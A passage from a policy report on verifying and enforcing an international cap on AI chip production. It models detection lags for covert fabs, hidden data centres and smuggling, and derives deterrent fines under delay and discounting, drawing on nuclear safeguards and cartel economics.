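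Construction time also helps inspectors, because a secret plant earns nothing until it opens. If building takes three years and inspectors discover the site after two, the builder has gained nothing despite the long detection lag. But a declared factory that falsifies its yield can sell its first undeclared chips within about six months. False accounts at known plants therefore look like a more serious threat to a production cap than secret plants, at least for now.

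### Finding the chips after they leave the factory

If inspectors miss the production, they may still find the chips in use. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how easy this would be for data centres of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat. It typically needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings below roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out on a satellite image.

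A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. A program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

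Electricity records are of limited help in finding secret data centres, because cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories also use power steadily day and night. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts, and a company could disguise a data centre as such a site.

All of these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that deliberate concealment could hide facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult. Scher and colleagues also regard sites above 100,000 as hard to hide. The batch in the example is therefore close to the limit of what a cheater could hide in one place. Splitting it among 20 buildings with 5,000 chips each would put each building below the size that satellites reliably detect,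 but it would require more staff and create more chances of a leak.

Investigators could also use sales records to look for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count, which found that companies had made 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had located the data centres of 15 percent of them from public sources, but could name the owners of 15.7 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million, which they take as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Because undeclared chips would not appear in these records, the limit holds only if inspectors have already prevented covert overproduction.

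Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project think governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips under the project's Plan A, using customer records and the size of most data centres. Their supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the agreement. They give an 80 percent chance that it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without leaving the United States unambiguous evidence. Their median, before allowing for later detection, was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 15 times the batch in the example. This estimate covers chips that a state hides before inspections begin, not new production, and it does not show how long detection would take.

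### Delays on record

Some dates are known for export-control cases and secret nuclear sites. In the table, "discovery" is the date the violation was first identified, publicly or officially, or a later date if that is the only one known.

| Case | Start | Discovery | Penalty or other response | Start to discovery | Discovery to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC-made chips in Huawei products | Unknown, after September 2020 | October 2024 | No fine announced by April 2025 | At most 4 years | More than 6 months |
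| Hao Global, smuggling of Nvidia chips | October 2024 | By October 2025 | Guilty plea in October 2025, sentence to follow | At most 1 year | Unknown |
| Supermicro employees, alleged diversion | By April 2025 | Indictment public by April 2026 | Charges only | Unknown, because the earlier hold is undated | Unknown |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2001 | August 2002 | UN sanctions, December 2006 | 1–2 years | 4 years 4 months |
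| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | Wider UN sanctions, June 2010 | 2–3 years | 9 months |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | Israeli air strike, September 2007 | About 6 years | About 5 months |

The Huawei case came to light when TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart one of the company's AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC. American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020. TSMC stopped deliveries to Sophgo, a Chinese design company that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The factory operated openly and had records of every wafer, but TSMC did not know who its real customer was. A cap on production would have included these chips regardless of who ordered them.

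The smuggling cases moved faster once investigators had a suspect. Hao Global, a Texas company, shipped chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s in that case, far fewer than the roughly 80,000 chips in the alleged Supermicro diversion. The larger scheme was not easy to stop despite its size. Prosecutors allege that Supermicro servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone.

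Other smugglers have operated for long periods even though outsiders knew they existed. In *Written Testimony* to a US House of Representatives committee, Allen said that industry sources had told him of large-scale H100 smuggling by early 2024. That summer, journalists interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, and Allen reported that the networks were still active afterwards. CNAS (2025) described sellers who used foreign shell companies and labelled shipments as tea or toys. Learning that smuggling happens is thus much easier than learning which company is doing it, so the detection lag for a particular smuggler can keep growing after the general practice is widely known.

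Small shipments take especially long to reconstruct. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips worth about $13.4 million in total. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, and the oldest took place roughly three years before the report.

None of the three nuclear sites had produced significant amounts of enriched uranium or plutonium when outsiders exposed it, because construction had taken so long. That fits the argument that a secret chip factory would give inspectors time. But the length of the delay depends on the starting date. Iran had been working on centrifuges in secret for about 18 years before the IAEA reported on the programme in 2003, and Natanz was only the programme's largest building. Iran also argued that its safeguards agreement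 did not yet oblige it to declare the plant. An agreement on chips would need to specify whether a violation begins with the construction of a secret factory or with the first wafer.

North Korea is a counterexample. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a finished enrichment hall with about 2,000 centrifuges, which it said were already running. International inspectors had left the country the year before.

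The time from discovery to penalty varied even more than the time to discovery. Israel was able to destroy Al Kibar within months because it acted alone, while the IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. Sanctions over Natanz took more than four years and needed the agreement of the major powers. Sanctions over Fordow took less than a year, but they extended several earlier rounds of UN Security Council sanctions on Iran.

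### The cases that nobody finds

A table of known cases leaves out every violator who was never caught. When the rules are recent, it is also biased towards short lags, because schemes that take longer to find are not in it yet. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so no smuggling case known by October 2026 can have a lag of more than four years.

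Epoch AI tried to estimate how much chip smuggling has gone unnoticed. Public allegations total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025, while Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 were smuggled. On that estimate, less than half of the smuggling has come to light, and probably even less, because some of the alleged diversions may be overstated. The share that investigators or journalists have noticed ranges from nearly all of it at the low end of Epoch's estimate (290,000) to less than a fifth at the high end (1.6 million).

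The median is based on two sets of evidence. The first is the known diversions, discounted for doubtful allegations and scaled up for undetected cases, which give a median of about 530,000. The second is the number of sellers in China and the quantities they handle, which give a median of about 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, though both calculations use some of the same press reports.

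For the scaling, Epoch AI assumed that about 25 percent of diversion had been detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. It based the central figure largely on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the figure is not a measurement of chip smuggling. It reasoned that detection rates should be higher for chip diversion than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

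A rough conversion turns these shares into yearly rates. Epoch AI puts about three quarters of the smuggled capacity in 2025, so when it published in April 2026 an average smuggled chip had been out of legal channels for about a year. If a share s of violations has come to light after t years and the detection rate λ is constant, then

λ = −ln(1 − s) / t.

With t equal to one year, a share of 25 percent gives a λ of about 0.29 a year and an average detection lag of three and a half years. The lag is nine and a half years for a share of 10 percent and seven and a half months for a share of 80 percent. Even this wide range is only indicative, because whole schemes come to light at once and some may never be discovered. It also applies to a trade without any system for tracking chips.

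Studies of price-fixing cartels appear to offer a firmer estimate of the chance of being caught in a given year. Economists put it at 13 to 17 percent, based on 184 American convictions between 1961 and 1988. A similar study of 86 European Commission convictions from 1969 to 2007 found about 13 percent, and one of more than 200 cartels in developing countries found 24 percent. Many later authors have used 15 percent.

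That reading is mistaken, according to Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* The studies measured how long convicted cartels had lasted. A cartel can end because the authorities discover it, but it can also collapse by itself when members undercut one another. If c is the yearly chance of collapse and λ the yearly chance of discovery while the cartel is active, the chance that it ends in a given year is

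1 − (1 − c)(1 − λ).

The data show only this total. A total of 15 percent could mean that λ is 15 percent and no cartels collapse, in which case the authorities eventually catch every cartel. It could equally mean that c is 10 percent and λ is about 5.6 percent. If a cartel that has just collapsed is as likely to be discovered as an active one, 63 percent of cartels escape in this second case, and 90 percent escape if λ is 1.5 percent with the same total. The published 13 to 17 percent is therefore an upper limit on the yearly chance of discovery, and it doesn't by itself show how many cartels go undiscovered.

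Convicted cartels can also differ from the rest. Easily detected cartels are over-represented among convictions and tend to be short-lived, which lowers the average duration in the sample. Unstable cartels often collapse before anyone notices them, which removes short-lived cases and raises the average. Harrington and Wei simulated 81 combinations of collapse and discovery rates. In most of them, the average duration in the sample was within 20 percent of the true average, and the largest error when the two rates were independent was about 34 percent. After correcting for the bias, they put the yearly chance of collapse or discovery at 17 percent. Sampling bias therefore matters less than the difficulty of separating collapse from discovery.

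The same confusion could arise with chips, because smuggling networks stop when supplies run out or legal sales resume, and a factory may overproduce only once. The durations in prosecutors' accounts would then be how long the schemes ran, which could be much shorter than the time it takes to discover them. Unlike a cartel that has ended, which leaves mainly documents and memories, a secret batch does leave physical evidence for as long as the chips exist.

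### How inspections set the lag

Past cases reflect the effort that past investigators made. Under an agreement with regular inspections, the parties could choose much of the lag themselves. Suppose inspectors visit a factory every τ months and each visit has an independent chance q of catching a continuing violation. If the violation starts at a random time between visits, the next visit comes τ/2 months later on average. Inspectors need 1/q visits on average to catch it, so after the first visit there are 1/q − 1 further intervals of τ months. The average detection lag is therefore

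τ/2 + τ(1/q − 1) = τ(1/q − 1/2).

Quarterly visits with a q of one half give 3 × (2 − 1/2) = 4.5 months. Other combinations give the following averages.

| Time between visits (τ) | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.6 months | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 months | 1.8 months | 4.5 months | 13.5 months |
| 12 months | 7.3 months | 18 months | 54 months |

Monthly visits that each catch one violation in five take an average of 4.5 months to detect a violation, the same as quarterly visits that each catch one in two. That lag corresponds to a detection rate λ of about 2.7 a year. (The rate can exceed 1 because it is the number of detections expected in a year if violations continued after each one.) This is more than nine times the rate implied by Epoch AI's central assumption about smuggling, and it would justify a much smaller fine.

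The formula underestimates the average delay if some violators hide better than others. Suppose q is 0.8 for half of all schemes and 0.2 for the rest. The average q is still one half, but quarterly visits catch the careless schemes after 2.25 months on average and the careful ones after 13.5, so the overall average is 7.9 months instead of 4.5. If false accounts deceive inspectors at every visit, q is zero and more frequent visits of the same kind would not help. Inspectors would need a different test, such as counting memory stacks. One order in Epoch AI's list, for 2,400 H100s, was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still counts those chips as diverted.

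Violators can also choose when to start. One who knows the schedule would begin the day after a visit, which makes the average lag τ/q, or six months in the quarterly example. *Timely Inspection and Deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) analyses inspection as a game between an inspector and an operator who both care how long detection takes.

Unpredictable timing can shorten the delay before detection, as a simple game of this kind shows. An inspector visits once during the year and once at the end, and each visit always detects a violation in progress. If the first visit always comes at midyear, the operator can start just after either visit and go undetected for six months. The inspector can instead pick the date of the first visit at random from the first 63 percent of the year, with a probability density of 1/(1 − t), where t is the fraction of the year that has passed.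 The average delay is then at most 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months, for any starting date the operator fixes in advance.

This improvement disappears if the operator can wait for the surprise visit and start immediately after it. An early visit then leaves most of the year free, while a late one gives a long delay to an operator who started in January. Whatever dates the inspector chooses, either starting in January or waiting for the visit will give the operator an average delay of at least six months. Chip factories have less control over timing, since a wafer started today will still be on the line in three months. If visits take place every three months, at least one will occur while a batch that takes five or six months is being made, even if the cheater times it perfectly.

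### What would count as a timely warning

The IAEA bases its inspection goals on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a weapon. Its timeliness goal is to detect diversion within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium in fresh form, three months for plutonium in spent fuel (longer under some newer arrangements), and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium. It estimates that conversion takes 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors could therefore meet the one-month goal and still discover that plutonium metal was missing only after a state had turned it into bomb parts. The goals apply to declared material and do not describe how quickly the IAEA finds secret sites.

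Applying the same method to chips would mean estimating how long the cheater still needs before it can sell or use them. An undeclared wafer at the start of production is about six months from becoming a working chip. A finished wafer is perhaps two months away, and a packaged chip may need only weeks to install. Inspectors would therefore have to check finished products more often than raw wafers, just as the IAEA checks plutonium more often than uranium ore products.

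How often inspectors need to visit depends on q, the chance that a single visit catches a violation. After n visits, the chance that they have found it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one half, three visits give 87.5 percent and four give 94 percent, so a 90 percent chance of detection requires four visits before the chips are ready. Over six months, that means visiting the wafer factory about every six weeks. For finished wafers, which have two months left, it means a visit about every two weeks. The quarterly schedule includes only two visits in six months, which leaves a one-in-four chance that the batch is completed before inspectors find it.

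A warning also has to come early enough for someone to act on it. If a council of states needs two months to order a factory to stop, inspectors have only four of the six months to detect secret production, so they must visit monthly. For finished wafers, the council's decision would use up the full two months available. The agreement would therefore have to let inspectors hold a suspicious shipment on their own authority, as the Commerce Department did with Supermicro's customer, and leave any dispute about the evidence until later.

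## The expected-penalty condition with delay and discounting

When dates are added to Becker's static condition, the cheater compares the present values of the gain and the penalty, meaning what each is worth on the day it decides whether to cheat. A fine F due in t years has a present value of F × e^(−rt), where r is the discount rate. The cheater doesn't know when inspectors will find the violation, so it must average this value over the possible dates.

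The result depends on how the cheater earns its gain and what it stands to lose. The conditions below for sellers, continuing producers and operators, and the figures that follow from them, are this report's own calculations. They use a detection rate λ of 0.25 a year, which makes the average detection lag four years, and a penalty delay L of two years. This λ is slightly below the 0.29 implied by Epoch AI's central assumption about chip smuggling. The two-year delay is between the nine months the UN took to widen its sanctions over Fordow and the more than four years it took to impose sanctions over Natanz.

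### A seller who collects the rent at once

Let S be the profit that a seller makes on the day of the sale. Inspectors find the violation in a short interval dt around year t with probability λ × e^(−λt) × dt, because it must stay hidden until then and come to light in that interval. The fine falls due L years later. Adding up all possible discovery dates gives the expected present value of the fine:

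F × ∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt) × e^(−r(t+L)) dt = F × λ/(r + λ) × e^(−rL).

The factor λ/(r + λ) is the loss of value during the wait for discovery, and e^(−rL) is the further loss between discovery and payment. Cheating stops paying when the whole expression is at least S, so the fine must satisfy

F ≥ S × (r + λ)/λ × e^(rL).

At a discount rate of 10 percent, the penalty multiple is 1.4 × 1.22, or about 1.7, so the fine for the $4 billion rent must be at least $6.8 billion. At 30 percent, the multiple is 2.2 × 1.82, or about 4.0, and the fine must be at least $16 billion. Inspectors are certain to find the violation eventually in this model, so the static rule would require a fine of only $4 billion. The rest of each fine offsets the discounting of a delayed penalty.

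Treating the penalty as certain to arrive after the average delay of six years overstates the required multiple. A fixed six-year delay would require a multiple of e^(0.6), or 1.8, at a discount rate of 10 percent and e^(1.8), or 6.0, at 30 percent. The true multiples are lower because the chance of an early discovery adds more to the present value of the fine than the chance of an equally late one takes away, and an impatient seller worries mostly about the first year or two.

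Inspectors may not search for ever. The agreement could set a limitation period, or the chips could wear out and the records disappear. If discovery is possible only for T years after the sale, the integral stops at T and the condition becomes

F ≥ S × (r + λ)/λ × e^(rL) / (1 − e^(−(r+λ)T)).

With T equal to five years, the multiple at a 10 percent discount rate rises from 1.7 to about 2.1, giving a fine of $8.3 billion. The seller now has a 29 percent chance of escaping the fine. At 30 percent, the multiple rises only from 4.0 to 4.3, because a seller that impatient already gave little weight to a fine more than five years away.

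### Production that continues until discovery

A factory that under-reports its yield month after month earns its gain gradually and stops earning when inspectors find out. Let g be its yearly profit from undeclared chips. It is still producing in year t only if nobody has discovered it, which has probability e^(−λt), so the present value of its expected gain is

∫₀^∞ g × e^(−λt) × e^(−rt) dt = g/(r + λ).

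The expected fine is the same as for the seller, F × λ/(r + λ) × e^(−rL). Both sides contain the factor 1/(r + λ), which cancels, leaving

F ≥ (g/λ) × e^(rL).

If the penalty takes effect on discovery, L is zero and the discount rate drops out of the condition, because the factory earns each month's profit in the same month that it runs the associated risk of paying F. If the expected penalty exceeds the profit in one month, it does so in every month, however little the owner cares about later months. With a delay L, each month's profit comes L years before the fine risked to earn it, so the discount rate matters.

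Suppose the cheater makes 25,000 undeclared chips a year instead of 100,000 at once. It earns $1 billion a year and is discovered after four years on average, so its average gain is $4 billion, the same as for the single batch. However, the fines needed are smaller.

| Discount rate | One batch, penalty on discovery | One batch, penalty two years later | Continuing, penalty on discovery | Continuing, penalty two years later |
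|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.6 billion | $6.8 billion | $4.0 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 30% | $8.8 billion | $16.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $7.3 billion |

A cheater would therefore prefer to make its chips in as short a time as possible, if this did not make it easier to detect.

Economists who study cartels have derived the same condition from a different model. *Antitrust Enforcement and Marginal Deterrence* (Houba, Motchenkova and Wen, 2011) models price-fixing firms whose cartel resumes after each fine. The value of the cartel to each member is one period's profit minus the expected fine, all divided by one minus the discount factor (the present value of a dollar received one period later). A more impatient firm values membership less, but impatience cannot make a profitable cartel unprofitable. Patience does affect whether members trust one another enough to keep prices up, but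 a chipmaker cheating alone doesn't have that problem.

In the cartel models, authorities can usually prosecute only current misconduct, but hidden chips remain as evidence after production ends. A factory that has already started therefore risks the same fixed fine whether it stops or carries on, so the fine gives it no reason to stop. A fine that satisfies the condition still deters a factory from starting, because stopping early would reduce its gain without reducing the fine it risks.

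### Dividing by the right probability

The standard rule for cartel fines comes from Becker and William Landes, an economist who applied Becker's approach to competition law in 1983. It sets the fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection and conviction, so that violators who pay also cover the harm done by those who escape. Boyer, Faye and colleagues (2019), in *Guiding Principles in Setting Cartel Sanctions*, explain how to apply it to a cartel that lasts several years. If the cartel makes an excess profit Δπ in each of N years and the chance of detection in any one year is α, the chance of detection at some point in those years is 1 − (1 − α)^N, and the fine is

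N × Δπ / (1 − (1 − α)^N).

Boyer and colleagues use the excess profit, the bulk of which comes from overcharging customers, to stand for the harm. (Under a chip cap the harm might be a greater risk of dangerous AI, which would be much harder to express in money. The gain is then only a lower limit for the penalty.)

They call it a common mistake to divide the profit of all N years by the one-year probability α. Suppose a cartel makes $1 billion a year for five years, with a 15 percent chance of detection each year. The cumulative probability of detection is 56 percent, so the correct fine under the rule is $5 billion divided by 56 percent, or $9.0 billion. Dividing by 15 percent instead gives $33 billion, almost four times as much, and the error grows with each additional year the cartel lasts.

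The same mistake is easy to make with the batch of chips. A λ of 0.25 gives a 22 percent chance of discovery within one year and a 71 percent chance within five. If inspectors search for five years, the static rule requires a fine of $4 billion divided by 0.71, or $5.6 billion. Using the one-year chance would give $18 billion. This is close to the $17 billion needed to deter a seller who discounts at 30 percent, but only by coincidence, because the calculation includes no discounting. It is also more than double the fine needed to deter a seller who discounts at 10 percent. A fine of $5.6 billion would be too small to deter either seller, because the cumulative probability corrects for the chance of escape but not for the delay before the fine arrives.

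Boyer and colleagues make the related criticism that this static rule treats a cartel as a single decision, when its members decide again in every period whether to continue. They describe a dynamic model by Allain, Boyer, Kotchoni and Ponssard in which the deterrent fine need only satisfy α × F ≥ Δπ, the same condition as for continuing production with no penalty delay. For the five-year cartel, this gives a fine of $6.7 billion instead of $9.0 billion. The two rules give the same fine for a cartel caught after one year, but only the static rule's fine rises with duration.

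The choice between the rules affects whether existing fines look adequate. Between 30 and 80 percent of the fines that the European Commission imposed on cartel members from 2005 to 2012 exceeded the dynamic level, depending on assumptions about overcharges, competitive margins and demand. *The Determination of Optimal Fines in Cartel Cases: The Myth of Underdeterrence* concludes from a similar comparison that a clear majority of the Commission's recent fines were large enough. Houba and colleagues instead accept earlier arguments that legal ceilings keep European and American fines too low to deter cartels.

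The more lenient dynamic rule suits a factory that cheats continuously, but it would be wrong for a chipmaker that sells one large batch, because that seller decides once and has the whole profit before any risk of punishment begins. Boyer and colleagues also warn that even a fine large enough to deter may not compensate the victims of a cartel that has lasted many years, and they recommend setting the fine at the larger of the deterrent amount and the accumulated excess profit.

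### An operator who risks only the chips

Now suppose that inspectors cannot collect a fine, perhaps because the operator has no assets within their reach, but can seize the chips when they find them. A chip that earns a × e^(−δt) a year has a lifetime value of a/(r + δ). With the risk of seizure, the operator receives the income in year t only if inspectors have not yet found the chip, so the expected value falls to

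∫₀^∞ a × e^(−δt) × e^(−rt) × e^(−λt) dt = a/(r + δ + λ).

The share of the original value that seizure removes, on average, is therefore

1 − (r + δ)/(r + δ + λ) = λ/(r + δ + λ).

The table applies this to chips with a lifetime value of $5 billion and a production cost of $1 billion, for an operator who discounts at 10 percent.

| | δ = 35% | δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of value removed by seizure on discovery | 36% | 56% |
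| Value that the operator keeps | $3.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Profit after production cost | $2.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Share removed if seizure comes two years after discovery | 15% | 37% |
| Profit after production cost in that case | $3.3 billion | $2.1 billion |

Forfeiture alone does not deter the operator in any of these cases. Even with slow depreciation and immediate seizure, they expect to keep more than twice what the chips cost to make. A two-year legal dispute during which the operator may keep using the chips makes forfeiture much weaker still. Each year of delay multiplies the value at stake by e^(−(r+δ)).

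How quickly would inspectors have to find the chips for forfeiture to be enough? The operator breaks even when the value it keeps equals its cost, which happens when

λ = (V/C − 1) × (r + δ),

where V is the lifetime value of the chips and C their production cost. Here V/C is 5, so λ must be at least 0.8 a year if depreciation is slow and 1.8 if it is fast. These rates correspond to average lags of 15 months and just under 7 months. Past smuggling cases give little reason to expect such speed, but quarterly factory visits that each have an even chance of catching a violation would achieve it, with a λ of about 2.7. The formula also shows why scarcity rent makes forfeiture harder to rely on. If chips sold for only twice their production cost, the required rates would be a quarter as high.

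Fast depreciation weakens forfeiture but not a fixed fine based on the original gain. The condition for the seller contains no δ, and it would take the same $6.8 billion fine to deter an operator who faces no forfeiture, since the operator's expected profit at the start is also $4 billion. Enforcers who rely on fixed fines therefore need to estimate only the gain at the start. If they rely on seizure, they must estimate how fast chips lose value, which the rental market has made difficult.

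The two penalties can be combined. If inspectors seize the chips on discovery and a court imposes a fine two years later, the fine has to cancel only the profit that remains after forfeiture. The required fine falls from $6.8 billion to $3.8 billion with fast depreciation and to $2.1 billion with slow depreciation.

The threat of seizure also affects a seller who no longer owns the chips, because buyers will pay less for something they may lose. A buyer with the same discount rate as the operator would pay up to $50,000 for a legal chip. For an undeclared one it would pay at most

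$50,000 × (r + δ)/(r + δ + λ),

which is about $32,000 with fast depreciation and $22,000 with slow depreciation. The seller's profit on the whole batch drops from $4 billion to $2.2 billion or $1.2 billion. These are the same profits that the operator made, since the buyer passes the entire cost of the risk back to the seller. The fall in price is larger for chips that hold their value, as the buyer has more to lose in later years.

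This only works if buyers know that the chips are undeclared and expect to lose them without compensation. Sellers would have an incentive to forge papers, because convincing ones would let them charge the full price. Buyers would also pay close to the full price if their own government protected the trade. An agreement could make buyers more careful by requiring them to check each chip against a register and denying compensation to anyone who did not.

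### Whose discount rate counts

The seller's required fine more than doubles when the discount rate rises from 10 to 30 percent, so the rate is one of the most important inputs. A company has no single discount rate, because its shareholders, managers and investment rules can each imply a different one.

*Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2023) has the best data. Its research team read 74,000 paragraphs from listed companies' calls with financial analysts and recorded what managers said about their cost of capital and the minimum return they required from new projects. The data cover about 2,500 companies in 20 countries between 2002 and 2021. On average, the companies put their cost of capital at 8.4 percent but required a return of 15.7 percent. The software company Intuit, for example, reported a cost of capital of 9 to 9.5 percent in 2014 and a required return of 15 percent.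 *Why do firms use high discount rates?* (Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues, 2016) found a similar gap in a survey of chief financial officers, whose companies used discount rates averaging twice their cost of capital.

Much of the gap between companies' required returns and their cost of capital has little to do with impatience. Many companies raise the required return to cover head-office costs that their project calculations leave out. Among companies that include all such costs, Gormsen and Huber found required returns much closer to the cost of capital. Their later summary, *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), puts the average gap at 3 percentage points. Jagannathan and colleagues attribute high rates to a shortage of managers and staff, which leads companies to pass up profitable projects so that they have the capacity for better ones later. A company that saves its resources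 for the future in this way might take a distant fine quite seriously.

Still, a company may well evaluate an illegal project the same way as a legal one, and it would then discount the fine at its required return. Gormsen and Huber found larger gaps at companies that face little competition, and few industries are as concentrated as advanced chipmaking. The average of 15.7 percent may therefore be too low for the companies that matter most under a cap.

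Shareholders might apply a lower rate than any of these. Investors demand high returns mainly for risks that rise and fall with the whole economy, and the chance that inspectors find a hidden batch has little to do with the economy. An investor who holds many different shares could reasonably discount the expected fine at close to the interest rate on safe debt. But if other investors don't know about the violation, the share price doesn't reflect the expected fine, and a shareholder who sells before discovery passes the loss to the buyer.

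Managers can avoid the penalty by leaving the company. Suppose a manager receives a bonus based on the profit from the batch and would lose a similar share of any later fine, but only if still employed there when the fine falls due. If the manager has a constant yearly rate m of leaving, the probability of still being there is e^(−m(t+L)). This has the same form as the discount factor, so the manager discounts the fine at r + m instead of r.

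| Decision-maker | Effective rate | Penalty multiple | Fine for the $4 billion batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor using a safe interest rate (assumed) | 4% | 1.3 | $5.0 billion |
| Company using its average cost of capital | 8.4% | 1.6 | $6.3 billion |
| Company using the average required return | 15.7% | 2.2 | $8.9 billion |
| Manager who discounts at 10% and expects to stay four years | 35% | 4.8 | $19 billion |
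| Manager who discounts at 10% and expects to stay two years | 60% | 11.3 | $45 billion |

The last two fines are too large to be practical, which is an argument for penalties on individuals, such as prison sentences or personal fines. These still threaten a manager who has moved to another company, so m no longer applies. For continuing production with an immediate penalty, m cancels, as r does, because a manager who leaves gives up the future profits as well as the risk of a penalty.

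Political leaders also leave office, and evidence suggests that they take this into account. *Fiscal Deficits and Executive Planning Horizons*, a study of 79 countries between 1980 and 2012, found that deficits rose significantly when governments knew they would not be in office again. Borrowing resembles breaking a cap because the benefit comes now and a successor bears much of the burden. But borrowing is a weaker guide to decisions about military technology, where a leader may care about the country's position long after leaving office.

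*The Politics of Diversion* found that leaders with short time horizons behaved more aggressively towards other states, but only if they risked losing power unconstitutionally, as in a coup. So a leader who expects to lose an election may be less likely to break an agreement than one who fears being overthrown. An autocrat who feels secure could be more patient than either.

A state's effective discount rate also includes the chance that the penalty never becomes enforceable. If the agreement has a 10 percent yearly chance of collapsing, and collapse cancels any unpaid penalties, a seller who otherwise discounts at 10 percent behaves as if the rate were 20 percent. The multiple rises from 1.7 to 2.7. A state attempting a breakout would also add the chance that it becomes too powerful to punish. Its calculation would then depend much more on its confidence in its plan than on its patience.

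### Does delay weaken deterrence in practice?

The formulas assume that people discount penalties in the same way as money in a bank. Listokin (2007) applied this assumption to sentencing in *Crime and (with a lag) punishment*, arguing that two offenders with the same nominal sentence receive unequal punishments if one waits longer for it, and that courts should keep the discounted sentence constant rather than the nominal one.

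People may not discount at a constant rate. *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime* (Wang and Pei, 2019) models drink-drivers using hyperbolic discounting, in which a penalty delayed by t years keeps 1/(1 + kt) of its force, with k measuring impatience. In this model, the jail term needed for deterrence grows in proportion to the delay, and faster for more impatient offenders. For a fine that arrives after exactly six years, a k of 0.3 gives a multiple of 2.8, against 6.0 for ordinary discounting at 30 percent. The ordinary formula could therefore overstate the fines needed after very long delays. Wang and Pei also surveyed 207 people and found that some did not discount at all while the rest varied widely. A fine calculated for the average person would not deter the most impatient, and the same would be true of a group of chipmakers.

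Direct evidence on how the timing of punishment affects crime is scarce. In *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, Dušek and Traxler (2024) surveyed researchers who had published on crime in leading journals. Nearly half thought that swiftness plays a major role in deterrence, but 35 percent knew of no evidence on the question and another 22 percent called the evidence scarce. The best-known evidence comes from HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii that punished violations immediately and reported large falls in drug use and crime. But HOPE also changed the certainty and severity of punishment, and later trials of similar programmes failed to reproduce its results. In Denmark, a change that sent young offenders to prison sooner after they were charged was followed by more reoffending, though the offenders' ages and time in custody also changed.

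Dušek and Traxler ran a cleaner test with speed cameras in a Czech town near Prague. When the system started, missing approvals and staff shortages delayed some tickets by up to three months. Later the researchers had the software randomly choose which tickets officials would process within a few days and which would wait two to four weeks. The two periods covered about 25,000 tickets. After a ticket arrived, drivers became 34 to 44 percent less likely to speed, and the delay made no detectable difference to this. However, drivers were 7 to 9 percent less likely to pay on time if the ticket went out four weeks or more after the offence, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign that nobody would pursue them.

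This result is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem. Most of the tickets were for about $40, and a three-month delay at 10 percent a year reduces the present value of such a fine by about $1, so no realistic discount rate would have produced a visible effect. The experiment also measured how drivers responded after being ticketed, not how the prospect of a delayed ticket affects people who haven't received one. The finding about payment may be more relevant to a chip agreement, since a company that has watched a council of states hesitate for two years could well conclude that it need not pay.

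In a laboratory experiment, Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2020, *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*) had people guess which of 32 cards a computer had drawn, and in some rounds let them cheat by looking. Cheating carried a 25 percent risk of a fine and a one-round suspension. The researchers varied whether cheaters learned if they had been caught at once or two rounds later, and whether the punishment followed immediately or after another two rounds. Delaying both the news and the punishment deterred cheating about as well as delaying neither, while delaying only one was less effective.

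Discounting cannot explain why the longest delay worked as well as no delay, but the game took place in one session, so there was almost no time over which to discount. Buckenmaier and colleagues suggest that people dislike waiting in uncertainty, which makes the wait part of the punishment. Executives hiding an illegal batch might feel a similar dread, though the company's investment calculation would not include it.

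Neither experiment involved large sums or delays of several years. The case for raising a chip penalty to compensate for delay therefore rests mainly on the well-documented way companies value distant costs when they invest, not on observed responses to late punishment.

### Faster detection or a larger fine

Enforcers can restore deterrence by raising the fine, finding violations sooner or shortening the procedure after discovery. The table shows the multiple needed for a seller who collects the rent at once.

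| Detection rate λ (average lag) | r = 10%, L = 2 years | r = 10%, L = 6 months | r = 30%, L = 2 years | r = 30%, L = 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (10 years) | 2.4 | 2.1 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
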